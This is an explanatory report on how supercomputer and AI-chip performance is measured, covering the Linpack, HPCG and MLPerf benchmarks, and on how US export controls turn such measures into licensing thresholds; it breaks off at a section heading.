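# Benchmarks and performance formulas for supercomputers and AI chips in export control

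## How computing power is counted and why export rules count it

An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has long controlled exports of powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China (GAO, 2000). Since October 2022 it has also controlled exports of chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). To decide which computers and chips count as powerful, governments choose a measure of computing power, set a threshold on it, and require a licence to export anything above the threshold.

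The choice of measure matters because no single number describes how fast a computer is. One machine can be faster than another on one program and much slower on a different program.

### What makes a computer fast

Most heavy computing, from simulating an explosion to training a language model, consists mainly of multiplying and adding large quantities of numbers. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, represents a number with some digits and an exponent. Arithmetic speed is therefore usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A trillion FLOP/s is one TFLOP/s, and a thousand trillion is one PFLOP/s.

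A figure in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without the precision, which is the number of bits that store each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, while the common 16-bit formats carry two or three. Scientific simulations typically need 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much lower precision, and their developers run them at 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes smaller circuits, so designers can fit more of these circuits into the same area of silicon. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does many operations in parallel. It may be many times faster at 16 bits than at 64, so it can be very good for AI but mediocre for physics simulations.

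The numbers also have to reach the arithmetic circuits, and most are stored in separate memory chips. Memory bandwidth is the rate, in bytes (eight bits each) per second, at which data can move between those chips and the processor. If bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic circuits sit idle for much of the time, however many there are.

Performance on large jobs also depends on the links between chips. A big simulation or AI model does not fit on one accelerator, so programmers divide it among hundreds or thousands, which must exchange intermediate results. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which they can do this. If the links are slow, a large group of fast chips can still run many small jobs well but will run a single large one poorly.

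### Peak and sustained performance

Peak performance is the highest arithmetic rate the hardware could reach in theory. Anyone with the design data can calculate it. Take an imaginary chip with 10,000 arithmetic units, each of which completes one 64-bit multiplication and one addition per clock tick, at 2.5 billion ticks per second:

10,000 × 2 × 2.5 billion = 50 trillion operations per second, or 50 TFLOP/s.

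Sustained performance is the rate the chip reaches on a real program. Suppose its memory can move 2.4 trillion bytes per second, and the program adds two very long lists of numbers, pair by pair. For each addition, the chip reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one, moving 24 bytes in all. Memory therefore limits the chip to 2.4 trillion ÷ 24, or 100 billion, additions per second, which is 0.1 TFLOP/s, or one five-hundredth of the peak.

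When the same chip multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers) with 10,000 rows and columns each, it performs about two trillion operations. The two matrices and the result hold 300 million numbers, or 2.4 billion bytes. If each number crosses the memory connection only once, the transfer takes 0.001 seconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.04 seconds, forty times as long, so memory speed barely limits the chip, and a good program can come close to 50 TFLOP/s. But if many such chips share a larger job and all stop for 0.01 seconds to exchange results after every 0.04 seconds of arithmetic, the average rate per chip drops to 40 TFLOP/s.

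The chip's speed is 50, 40 or 0.1 TFLOP/s, depending on what is measured. Matrix multiplication dominates AI training, which is one reason arithmetic rates get so much attention in AI policy. Many scientific programs behave more like the list addition.

### Specifications, control formulas and benchmark scores

People who argue about export thresholds use numbers from different sources, so they can easily misunderstand each other. A specification is a property that the maker states for a product, such as its clock rate, its memory bandwidth or a peak performance of 50 TFLOP/s. Engineers know it before the first unit ships.

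A control formula is a calculation in a legal text that turns specifications into one number to compare with a threshold. US rules now use two main formulas. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) rates whole computers and counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or longer. Total Processing Performance (TPP) rates AI chips by multiplying the arithmetic rate, in TFLOP/s, by the bit length. The imaginary chip performs 50 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, so its TPP is 50 × 64 = 3,200.

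A benchmark score comes from running a fixed task under fixed rules and timing it. This requires a working machine, software suited to it, and someone who can tune both well. The score also depends on the task. The imaginary chip would perform near its peak on a benchmark built on matrix multiplication, but would rank near the bottom of any table if the benchmark were built on list addition.

A formula can also draw on benchmark results. When the US government replaced its old formula for computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the weights in the new one reflected how different types of machine performed on applications and on a standard benchmark. Officials used those measurements only when they wrote the rule, and exporters who apply the formula don't run any tests.

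### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers export controls on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Its rules form the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Control List, which is attached to them, has ten broad categories, each with five product groups. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4A003, the entry for computers, the 4 stands for the computer category and the A for equipment, as opposed to software (D) or technology (E). In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics.

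Exporters are usually responsible for finding the right code themselves. *What is an ECCN?*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives three ways to do this: ask the manufacturer, compare the product's technical specifications with the list, or ask BIS for a ruling. If no entry fits, the item may fall into a residual class, EAR99, which seldom needs a licence. Because exporters usually classify their own products, any measure of computing power must let a distributor who has never switched a machine on work out which side of the threshold it falls on.

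The code alone does not settle whether an exporter needs a licence. BIS lists the other considerations as the destination, the end-user and the end-use, and adds that most US commercial exports need no licence at all. Computing controls make use of every one of these:

- *Destination.* In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule of November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.
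- *End-user.* In 2015 BIS put four Chinese organisations on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to extra restrictions, because it believed that supercomputers they were involved with served nuclear explosive activities.
- *End-use.* The November 2026 rule also covers chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world, if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.

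When an export needs a licence, officials review the application under a stated policy. In 2022, BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most cases involving advanced chips going to China, which means officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. Under other policies, officials presume approval or make no presumption.

Some of these controls are international. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996, after the Cold War regime COCOM ended. Its 42 member states, which include Russia but not China, keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Computers are Category 4 of the dual-use list. The members meet once a year and decide by consensus, so a single government can block a change to the lists. Each member applies the lists under its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

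Wassenaar members agreed on APP in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote it into US rules the following April. The chip controls, by contrast, began as a unilateral US measure. BIS created entry 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and said it would substitute multilateral controls if an international regime adopted them. An American chip exporter may therefore face a threshold that a competitor elsewhere does not, and American industry has complained about this ever since.

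### What the controls are meant to prevent

Nuclear weapons come first in nearly every official account of why computing power is controlled. Designers can simulate a warhead's behaviour instead of exploding one, and these simulations typically use 64-bit arithmetic. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists four areas of concern that the executive branch had identified: nuclear weapons programmes, cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), conventional weapons and military operations. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, from the mid-2000s, added the simulation of chemical and biological weapons production.

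By 2022 the list of concerns had grown, and AI appeared throughout it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics. It also pointed to autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and to the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It cited surveillance of citizens as a human rights concern. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that advanced chips can also contribute indirectly, because a model trained on them can improve the design and use of weapons. The November 2026 rule extends the concern to cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation".

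These purposes call for different kinds of computing. Warhead simulation relies on 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and often on memory speed. Code-breaking mostly uses whole-number and logical operations, which FLOP/s does not count. Military AI uses low-precision arithmetic, and training a large model also requires fast links among thousands of chips. A measure that ranks machines well for one purpose can rank them poorly for another, so a government's existing measure becomes less adequate as its concerns widen.

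Measures of speed also do not show what a machine is for. The November 2026 restriction on data centres exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS does not see the same threat in them, though they can run on the same chips. Export rules still control hardware by its computing power because officials often cannot establish its use, while a performance figure is at least available at the time of sale. BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it harder to tell which items serve a restricted end-use.

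The newest of these documents use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to make that change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and exempts old rules. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are therefore AI chips. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

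### Why the threshold keeps moving

"High-performance computer" has no fixed technical meaning in export control. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the Commerce Department treats a computer as high-performance if it exceeds the threshold and so needs a licence. The threshold is meant to separate machines of concern from ordinary ones, but ordinary computers soon become fast enough to exceed it. The national security threshold was 260 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of the formula then in force) until 1998, when the government raised it to 2,000. Another threshold, for unilateral anti-terrorism controls, was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a personal computer chip from 1985. BIS said in 2006 that its supercomputer rules had drawn many questions from people who only used personal computers.

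A fixed threshold burdens trade in goods that anyone can buy elsewhere. But Congress did not want the executive to raise the threshold casually, so a 1997 law required the president to justify any change for sensitive destinations in a report to Congress. The report had to cover, among other things, the extent to which other countries already offered computers of the newly permitted power and what military uses such computers could have (GAO, 2006).

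Those two tests can conflict, because a simulation that was useful to a weapons designer in 1998 remains useful even when an office computer can run it. A select committee of the US House of Representatives judged in *High Performance Computers* that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could serve nuclear weapons design, although designers did not strictly need them. The 2006 threshold was far above that level. BIS justified it partly by pointing to Chinese clusters, built from widely available parts, that already ranked among the fastest computers in the world. That argument concerns what the United States could still withhold, and does not show that the newly decontrolled machines were harmless. GAO had complained in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not identified how much performance countries of concern needed for military uses. Without such figures, regulators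 tend to set thresholds according to what is already on the market.

Better measures also have drawbacks. BIS noted in 2006 that people had proposed alternatives ranging from counting processors to formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. It found that all the alternatives raised problems of definition or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data. After the chip controls of 2022, one company or trade group complained that only a few specialists could understand the rules, and that cautious firms would block legitimate sales. BIS disputed the first point but still simplified the calculation in 3A090 after long discussions with its technical advisory committees, including the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC), through which industry advises on controls.

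A usable number therefore has to track the capability that governments want to control because they worry about warheads or military AI. An exporter must also be able to apply it using a data sheet, and an inspector who doubts the data sheet must be able to check it.

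## Benchmarks for scientific supercomputers

The main benchmark for scientific supercomputers has nearly always been some form of Linpack, which began as a library of routines for solving equations. Its 1979 user guide included timings on 23 computers so readers could estimate how long their problems would take. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the collection of timings then grew "more as a hobby than anything else". Since 1993, the TOP500 project has used a version of Linpack for large parallel machines to rank the world's fastest computers twice a year.

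### High-Performance Linpack

Many sites run the program High-Performance Linpack (HPL) for the list. HPL solves a dense system of n linear equations with n unknowns. In a dense system, every unknown appears in every equation, so the coefficients fill an n × n table. HPL generates the coefficients pseudo-randomly and calculates in 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

HPL solves the equations by elimination, as taught in school algebra. It subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of the others to remove the first unknown. It then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from the equations after it, and continues until the last equation has only one unknown left. Then it works backwards to find the unknowns one by one. Mathematicians call the elimination stage LU factorisation. Before removing each unknown, HPL picks the remaining equation in which that unknown has the largest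 coefficient. This step, called partial pivoting, avoids dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors.

The number of operations follows from the method. When m equations remain, removing one unknown from them changes about m² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. The step therefore costs about 2m² operations. Adding up 2m² for every m from 1 to n gives about (2/3)n³. Working backwards takes only a small multiple of n² operations, which is negligible when n is large. The score is:

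HPL performance = (2/3)n³ ÷ time in seconds

With n = 1,000,000, the count is about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A machine that finishes in 667 seconds scores 1 PFLOP/s. The table of coefficients holds 10¹² numbers of 8 bytes each, so the machine needs at least 8 trillion bytes of memory.

Sites may choose n themselves, and they make it as large as they can. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so processors wait for data less often on a bigger problem. As a rule of thumb, TOP500 suggests filling about 80% of the memory. In the raw data of the June 2026 list, compiled by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), n was 37,647,359 for the leader, a Chinese machine named LineShine, and 24,768,000 for the runner-up, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. By the formula, LineShine's run took about four and a half hours and El Capitan's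 took 93 minutes. At its listed power of 42 megawatts, LineShine would have used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity on the run.

Sites may also rewrite the software, as long as the answer is accurate enough and the method stays the same. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations. The score is calculated from (2/3)n³ operations regardless of how many the machine performs, so using Strassen's method would inflate it. The rules also forbid solving the problem at lower precision and then refining the answer, and emulating floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. These last two bans have become more important as chipmakers devote more circuitry to low-precision arithmetic for AI.

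### Rmax and Rpeak

The TOP500 list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the best HPL score the site achieved. Rpeak is the machine's peak performance at 64 bits.

Dividing Rmax by Rpeak gives the fraction of its peak that a machine reached. LineShine reached 80%, with an Rmax of 2,198 PFLOP/s and an Rpeak of 2,736 PFLOP/s. El Capitan reached 64% of a slightly higher peak, and Aurora, another American machine, reached 51% of its own. The list would therefore have a different leader if it ranked machines by peak. US export rules define a supercomputer by its theoretical capacity rather than by a measured score.

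A low fraction can result from slow links between processors, software that needs more tuning, or the way the site calculated the peak. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood calls Rpeak "poorly defined" because it depends on how the person running the benchmark interprets a chip's theoretical maximum. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, for example, has special matrix circuits with about twice the 64-bit rate of its ordinary ones, so its peak roughly doubles if the site counts them. Clock rates add to the uncertainty because TOP500 (2026) uses the processor's advertised rate, though many processors can run faster for a while. The HPL score does not have this problem because it is a fixed operation count divided by the measured run time.

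### HPCG

In most physical simulations, the equations are sparse rather than dense, meaning that each equation contains only a handful of the unknowns and the coefficients of the rest are zero. For example, a program that models heat flowing through a block of metal divides the block into a grid of points, and the temperature at each point depends directly only on the temperatures at the points next to it.

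The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) uses sparse equations that, according to the *HPCG Specification*, resemble this heat problem in three dimensions. Each equation links a point to at most 26 neighbours. HPCG starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Each round multiplies the coefficients by a list of trial values and combines numbers from the whole machine into totals that determine the size of the next correction. A rough solver, which also works on coarser versions of the grid, reduces the number of rounds needed. The score is again the number of operations divided by the time. An official run must last at least 30 minutes. Sites may reorder the grid points but may not replace the rough solver.

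HPCG scores are far below peak because sparse equations need a lot of data for very little arithmetic. For each coefficient, the processor typically reads an 8-byte number and a 4-byte label that identifies the unknown, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is 12 bytes for two operations, or 6 bytes per operation. The imaginary chip from the previous section has a peak of 50 TFLOP/s and memory that moves 2.4 trillion bytes per second. At 6 bytes per operation, it could manage at most 0.4 TFLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak. LineShine's HPCG score of 22 PFLOP/s is also 0.8% of its peak.

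Engineers measure memory alone with STREAM, a short program that copies and adds very long lists of numbers and reports the bandwidth in gigabytes per second. Graph500 generates a huge network of points and links, starts at one point, and finds every other point it can reach. The score is the number of links followed per second. The search needs almost no floating-point arithmetic and depends mainly on how quickly the machine can fetch small pieces of data from scattered places. Analysts face similar problems when they look for connections in large sets of records.

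### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP (MxP stands for mixed precision) solves a dense system of linear equations, as HPL does, but allows low-precision arithmetic. The program does the elimination, which takes most of the computation, at low precision, such as 16 bits, and gets a rough answer. It puts this answer back into the original equations and calculates at higher precision how far each one is off. It then reuses the elimination to compute a correction from these errors, and repeats the check and correction until the answer is as accurate as one from 64-bit arithmetic.

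A single equation shows why this works. To solve 3x = 1, a machine that keeps only two digits calculates 1 ÷ 3 as 0.33. A precise check gives 3 × 0.33 = 0.99, which is 0.01 too small. Multiplying this error by the same rough 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, so the new answer is 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333.

Each correction takes only a multiple of n² operations, while the elimination takes (2/3)n³. Nearly all the arithmetic therefore runs at the speed of the low-precision circuits, and a machine can score well above its 64-bit peak. But the benchmark still measures how fast a machine solves equations, and training a language model also depends on other operations and on a different pattern of traffic between chips. The industry uses a separate set of tests, MLPerf, to measure training.

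### How the order changes

The table gives figures for three machines, taken from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which accompanied the June list. The top ten did not change in the November list, according to TOP500 (2026). LineShine and El Capitan lead the list, and Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, is ninth.

| Machine | Peak at 64 bits (PFLOP/s) | HPL (PFLOP/s) | HPCG (PFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (PFLOP/s) |
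|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 2,198 (80% of peak) | 22.0 (0.8%) | 7,923 (290%) |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 (64%) | 17.4 (0.6%) | 16,700 (592%) |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 442 (82%) | 16.0 (3.0%) | 2,000 (372%) |

Of the three, El Capitan has the highest peak and by far the highest HPL-MxP score, while LineShine has the highest HPL and HPCG scores. El Capitan's HPL-MxP run used about 3% fewer cores than its HPL run, so the table slightly understates its lead. Fugaku has less than a fifth of El Capitan's peak but nearly the same HPCG score. Its processors can move about 0.3 bytes to or from memory per operation at their peak rate, roughly six times as much as the imaginary chip.

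LineShine does relatively poorly at low precision because it has only general-purpose processors. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that its HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times its HPL score and links this to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from NVIDIA's B200 accelerators, is at the other extreme. It scores 135 PFLOP/s on HPL (21st place) and 3,300 PFLOP/s on HPL-MxP (seventh). LineShine is sixteen times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. The difference between the two machines therefore matters much more to an official worried about warhead simulation than to one worried about AI.

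### Does HPL still represent scientific work?

HPL spends most of its time on dense matrix multiplication, and critics object that scientific programs mostly do other kinds of computation. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), of the chipmaker AMD, provide evidence for this in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. They measured 47 configurations of eleven scientific programs and benchmarks on AMD accelerators. Memory bandwidth limited most of them, and dense matrix multiplication made up only a small part of the 64-bit arithmetic. The team estimates that large, dense multiplications dominate less than 10% of supercomputing work. The estimate depends on the sample, which consists largely of small stand-ins for full applications and does not reflect how many hours supercomputers spend on each kind of program.

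Sandia National Laboratories' *HPCG Benchmark* accepts that HPL still represents some important applications, though not all. HPCG's developers also want it to influence supercomputer design, since a manufacturer whose customers look only at HPL has little reason to spend money on memory.

64-bit arithmetic speed still matters, and chipmakers have cut it so far that it is becoming the bottleneck again. Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on the machine as well as the program. NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator performs 33 TFLOP/s at 64 bits and moves 22 trillion bytes per second, or 1.5 operations per byte. Arithmetic limits a program that needs more operations per byte than this, and memory limits the rest. For AMD's MI455X, which is built mainly for AI, the dividing line is only about 0.21. Świrydowicz and colleagues project that, of the 131 pieces of code they measured, about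 50 would switch from being limited by memory to being limited by arithmetic on Rubin, and about 100 would do so on the MI455X.

Some researchers think this bottleneck can be avoided. Software can split each 64-bit number into several shorter ones, multiply these on the fast low-precision circuits and reassemble the result. NVIDIA reports 200 TFLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin this way, six times the native rate. Matsuoka, who directs the Japanese centre that runs Fugaku, argues in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) that 8-bit circuits could do most of the matrix work in many 64-bit programs if certain conditions on storage and numerical accuracy hold. The AMD team is more sceptical. In its tests on AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B200, emulation with 8-bit whole numbers was faster than native arithmetic only for matrices with about 4,000 rows or more. Emulation could also triple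 the memory needed, and it lost accuracy when the numbers within a matrix differed greatly in size. AMD competes with NVIDIA and has a commercial interest in the answer, but its findings are specific enough for others to test.

If Matsuoka is right, a chip with little 64-bit hardware could still run serious simulations, and export controls based on native 64-bit speed would underrate it. HPL would also miss at least part of this ability, because its rules forbid emulation with whole-number arithmetic.

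Defenders of HPL point to its long record. Slides in NLA Group's *top500 accidential benchmarking* (2021) credit Linpack with simplicity, a problem that scales easily with the machines, and "correct long-term trends". In 1993 the fastest machine in TOP500's historical table, Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel, scored 124.5 billion FLOP/s, or 53% of its peak. Japan's Earth Simulator reached 87% of its peak in 2002. LineShine is about 18 million times as fast as the 1993 machine on the same kind of problem, with the same precision and method of counting operations. HPCG doesn't allow such a comparison because its first list dates from 2014 and had only 15 entries. The TOP500's organisers acknowledge that HPL does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

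HPL is best suited to tracking one kind of capability over time and less suited to comparing two machines for a particular purpose, which is what a licensing officer has to do.

### A list of volunteers

The TOP500 covers only machines whose owners or makers submit a result. Its organisers compare sources and contact a random sample of sites to confirm the details. They reserve the right to verify scores independently, and they exclude machines assembled just to run Linpack. These checks make a listed score fairly good evidence that a machine reached that speed. A machine missing from the list may be slow, but it may also be secret or busy with other work.

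The TOP500 list can omit powerful machines, as China's case shows. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several exascale machines (around 1,000 PFLOP/s or more) but no longer took part in the list. LineShine then appeared on the list in June 2026 as the first Chinese leader since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. It was nearly 24 times as fast as TaihuLight, which had scored 93 PFLOP/s. According to the raw data, LineShine was installed or last had a major update in 2025, so it may have been running for months before it joined the list.

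No other large Chinese system joined the TOP500 in November 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese machines on the list and 163 American ones. In 2019 China had more than 200. Taken at face value, these counts would suggest that Chinese supercomputing had collapsed, even though China's best machine ranks first.

Chinese centres have a plausible reason not to publicise their supercomputers, because foreign officials can learn from a TOP500 entry what processors a machine contains, how many there are and how fast they run together. LineShine belongs to the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which the US government added to its Entity List in 2021. LineShine's entry does not name the maker of its processors, but Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* identifies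 the maker as Huawei.

Participation in the other benchmarks is lower still. The HPCG list had 129 machines in late 2025, about a quarter as many as the TOP500 (HPCG 2025). JUPITER Booster, Europe's fastest computer, had no HPCG result in June 2026. Sites can withhold disappointing scores, so the published HPCG results may look better than those of supercomputers in general.

The largest gap in the Top500 list may be commercial machines. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as five hundred machines that "happened to submit" results. A company that rents out its accelerators or trains models on them gains little from stopping this work for hours to run HPL. Microsoft is an exception, and its Eagle system ranks seventh. From Eagle and similar systems, Lockwood estimates that each H100 accelerator adds 36 to 43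 TFLOP/s to an HPL score, and finds that scores grow in proportion to machine size. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size that AI companies reached in 2024, would score about 4,000 PFLOP/s. That is nearly twice LineShine's result, but no machine on the list has such a score.

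## Benchmarks for AI training and inference

AI companies seldom run HPL on their largest clusters. The industry instead compares AI hardware with MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that dates from 2018 and uses real AI models. MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, has more than 125 members and affiliates (MLCommons, 2026), including NVIDIA. MLPerf has separate suites for training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which a trained model answers requests.

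### MLPerf Training

Each test in MLPerf Training fixes a model, a dataset and a quality target. The score is the time a system takes to train the model to that target. In the Llama 3.1 8B test, for example, the system trains a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large collection of web text. The system periodically checks how well the model predicts text it has not trained on, and timing ends when the error falls to the target. Chance affects how quickly a model learns, so submitters repeat each run, discard the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest.

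The accuracy target matters because submitters may choose the numerical precision. Suppose a system performs 100 training steps per minute at 8 bits and reaches the target after 1,000 steps, or 10 minutes. At 4 bits it performs 180 steps per minute. The 4-bit run takes about 11 minutes if rounding errors slow learning so much that the model needs 2,000 steps, but about 6 minutes if it needs only 1,100. A benchmark that counted steps per minute would score the 4-bit version higher in both cases. Submitters in the June 2026 round used several methods of 4-bit training, and MLCommons relies on the accuracy target to show the differences between them.

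This protection is limited because the tests cover only a small part of a full training run. In June, 8,192 NVIDIA chips reached the target for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, in 2.02 minutes, or about 276 chip-hours. Its developer, DeepSeek, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on older chips to train the original model. A low-precision method could work well in the test and still fail weeks into a full run. Because the test covers so little of the training, the result also does not support NVIDIA's statement that such clusters compress "multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours".

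MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use the reference model, while the open division allows a different model or retraining. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a guide for buyers, advises comparing vendors only on closed results. Each result is also labeled to show whether the system is already available to buy or rent, a preview of a product due by the next round, or a research or internal machine.

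Before MLCommons publishes a round, submitters examine one another's code and results and can raise objections. Most of these reviewers are competitors, so they have the skill and motive to find rule violations. Some problems still emerge later, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* lists published results that the consortium has since modified or invalidated. The review does not cover how companies advertise their scores. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects the submitters' own descriptions of their entries, with a notice that these do not reflect the consortium's views.

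### How far more chips shorten the run

The June round, version 6.0, drew 24 organisations with 95 different systems and 13 types of accelerator. The largest model in the round, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). A router in the model sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. The experts are on different chips, so this causes heavy traffic between the chips.

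Only systems with NVIDIA chips ran this test. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* gives the times for the GB300, which NVIDIA sells in racks of 72 linked chips. The last two columns are calculated from those times.

| GB300 chips | Minutes to target | Speed compared with 256 chips | Share of ideal speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 27.6 | 1.0 | 100% |
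| 2,048 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 62% |
| 4,096 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 56% |
| 8,192 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 43% |

With 32 times as many chips, the run was less than 14 times as fast. One reason is that the chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging results. Another is that engineers have to process more examples in each step to keep thousands of chips busy. Beyond a certain number per step, the model learns less from each example, so it needs more of them in total. Time to train includes both losses, but a count of operations per second includes only the first. Fixed delays also take up a larger share of a two-minute run than of a two-month one, so real training probably scales better than the table suggests.

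The next round, version 6.1, came out on 16 November 2026 and included NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that increasing the number of these chips from 256 to 1,024 cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about four, or 97% of the ideal speed-up. This result covers only a fourfold increase at the small end of the range, where scaling is easiest. The largest entries, from NVIDIA and Microsoft, each used 10,240 chips of earlier types, about a tenth of the size of the clusters that AI companies were building in 2024.

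The November round had seven tests. Three covered the main stage of language-model training, using DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B, a mixture-of-experts model smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Two adapted an existing language model, one of them by reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error. The last two trained an image generator and a recommender system. NVIDIA (2026) compared Vera Rubin with its predecessor, the GB300, on each test, using equal numbers of chips. Vera Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 but 1.4 times as fast on the recommender and on reinforcement learning. Even between successive products from one maker, the speedup therefore depends on the type of AI training.

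Two of the seven tests were new since June, replacing an older recommender and Llama 3.1 405B, which had been the largest conventional language model in the suite. Frequent replacement keeps MLPerf close to current practice but prevents anyone from building a long record like HPL's.

MLPerf results are also easy to misread because submitters choose how many chips to use. Mujtaba's article compares NVIDIA's best time on Llama 3.1 8B, 4.46 minutes, with the nearest alternative's 58.63 minutes and finds a thirteenfold difference. But NVIDIA's entry used 1,024 chips, while the other used 16 AMD MI350X chips. With eight chips each, NVIDIA's GB300 took 63.5 minutes and AMD's faster MI355X took 86.8, a ratio of 1.4. NVIDIA's older GB200 took 82.2 minutes, only about 5% less than the MI355X. The thirteenfold figure does reflect a real difference, in that NVIDIA's customers had shown they could make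 a thousand chips work together on this task. AMD (2026) describes its June entries as its first step beyond single-server results.

### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. For language models, the score is usually in tokens per second. Submitters may lower the numerical precision and rewrite the software, but accuracy must stay close to the reference version's, typically within 1%.

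A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token. It can use one read for many users, so serving users in large groups raises total output, but each user waits longer for each token. MLPerf has several scenarios because a system that maximised total output could be too slow for all its users.

In the *offline* scenario, all requests are available at the start and the system may process them in any order, as when a company summarises a million documents overnight. In the *server* scenario, requests arrive at irregular intervals, and the system must deliver both the first token and the tokens that follow within set time limits for nearly all users. The score is the highest rate at which the system meets these limits. Some models also have an *interactive* scenario with stricter limits. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the interactive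 scenario requires tokens to arrive five times as fast as in the server scenario.

The time limits have a large effect. In version 6.0 of the suite, which MLCommons published in April 2026, NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GB300 chips. The same chips produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline but 1.56 million in the server scenario, 38% less.

Version 6.1 followed on 16 September 2026, with a record 30 organisations taking part. One new test timed a whole chain of models that searches documents and writes an answer from what it finds. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that an AMD cluster had the highest total output on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios. AMD had submitted nothing for this model in April. Its cluster had 512 chips, while NVIDIA's largest had 288, so the ranking does not show which chip is faster.

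Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA entered as a preview, had up to 3.7 times the output of the GB300, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* attributes much of the lead to electricity, because each new chip can draw 2,300 watts and each GB300 at most 1,400. Dividing by those limits reduces the advantage to about 2.3 times, which is the figure that would matter to a buyer with a fixed power supply, while an official who counts chips crossing a border would care about the 3.7.

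### Software gains on unchanged hardware

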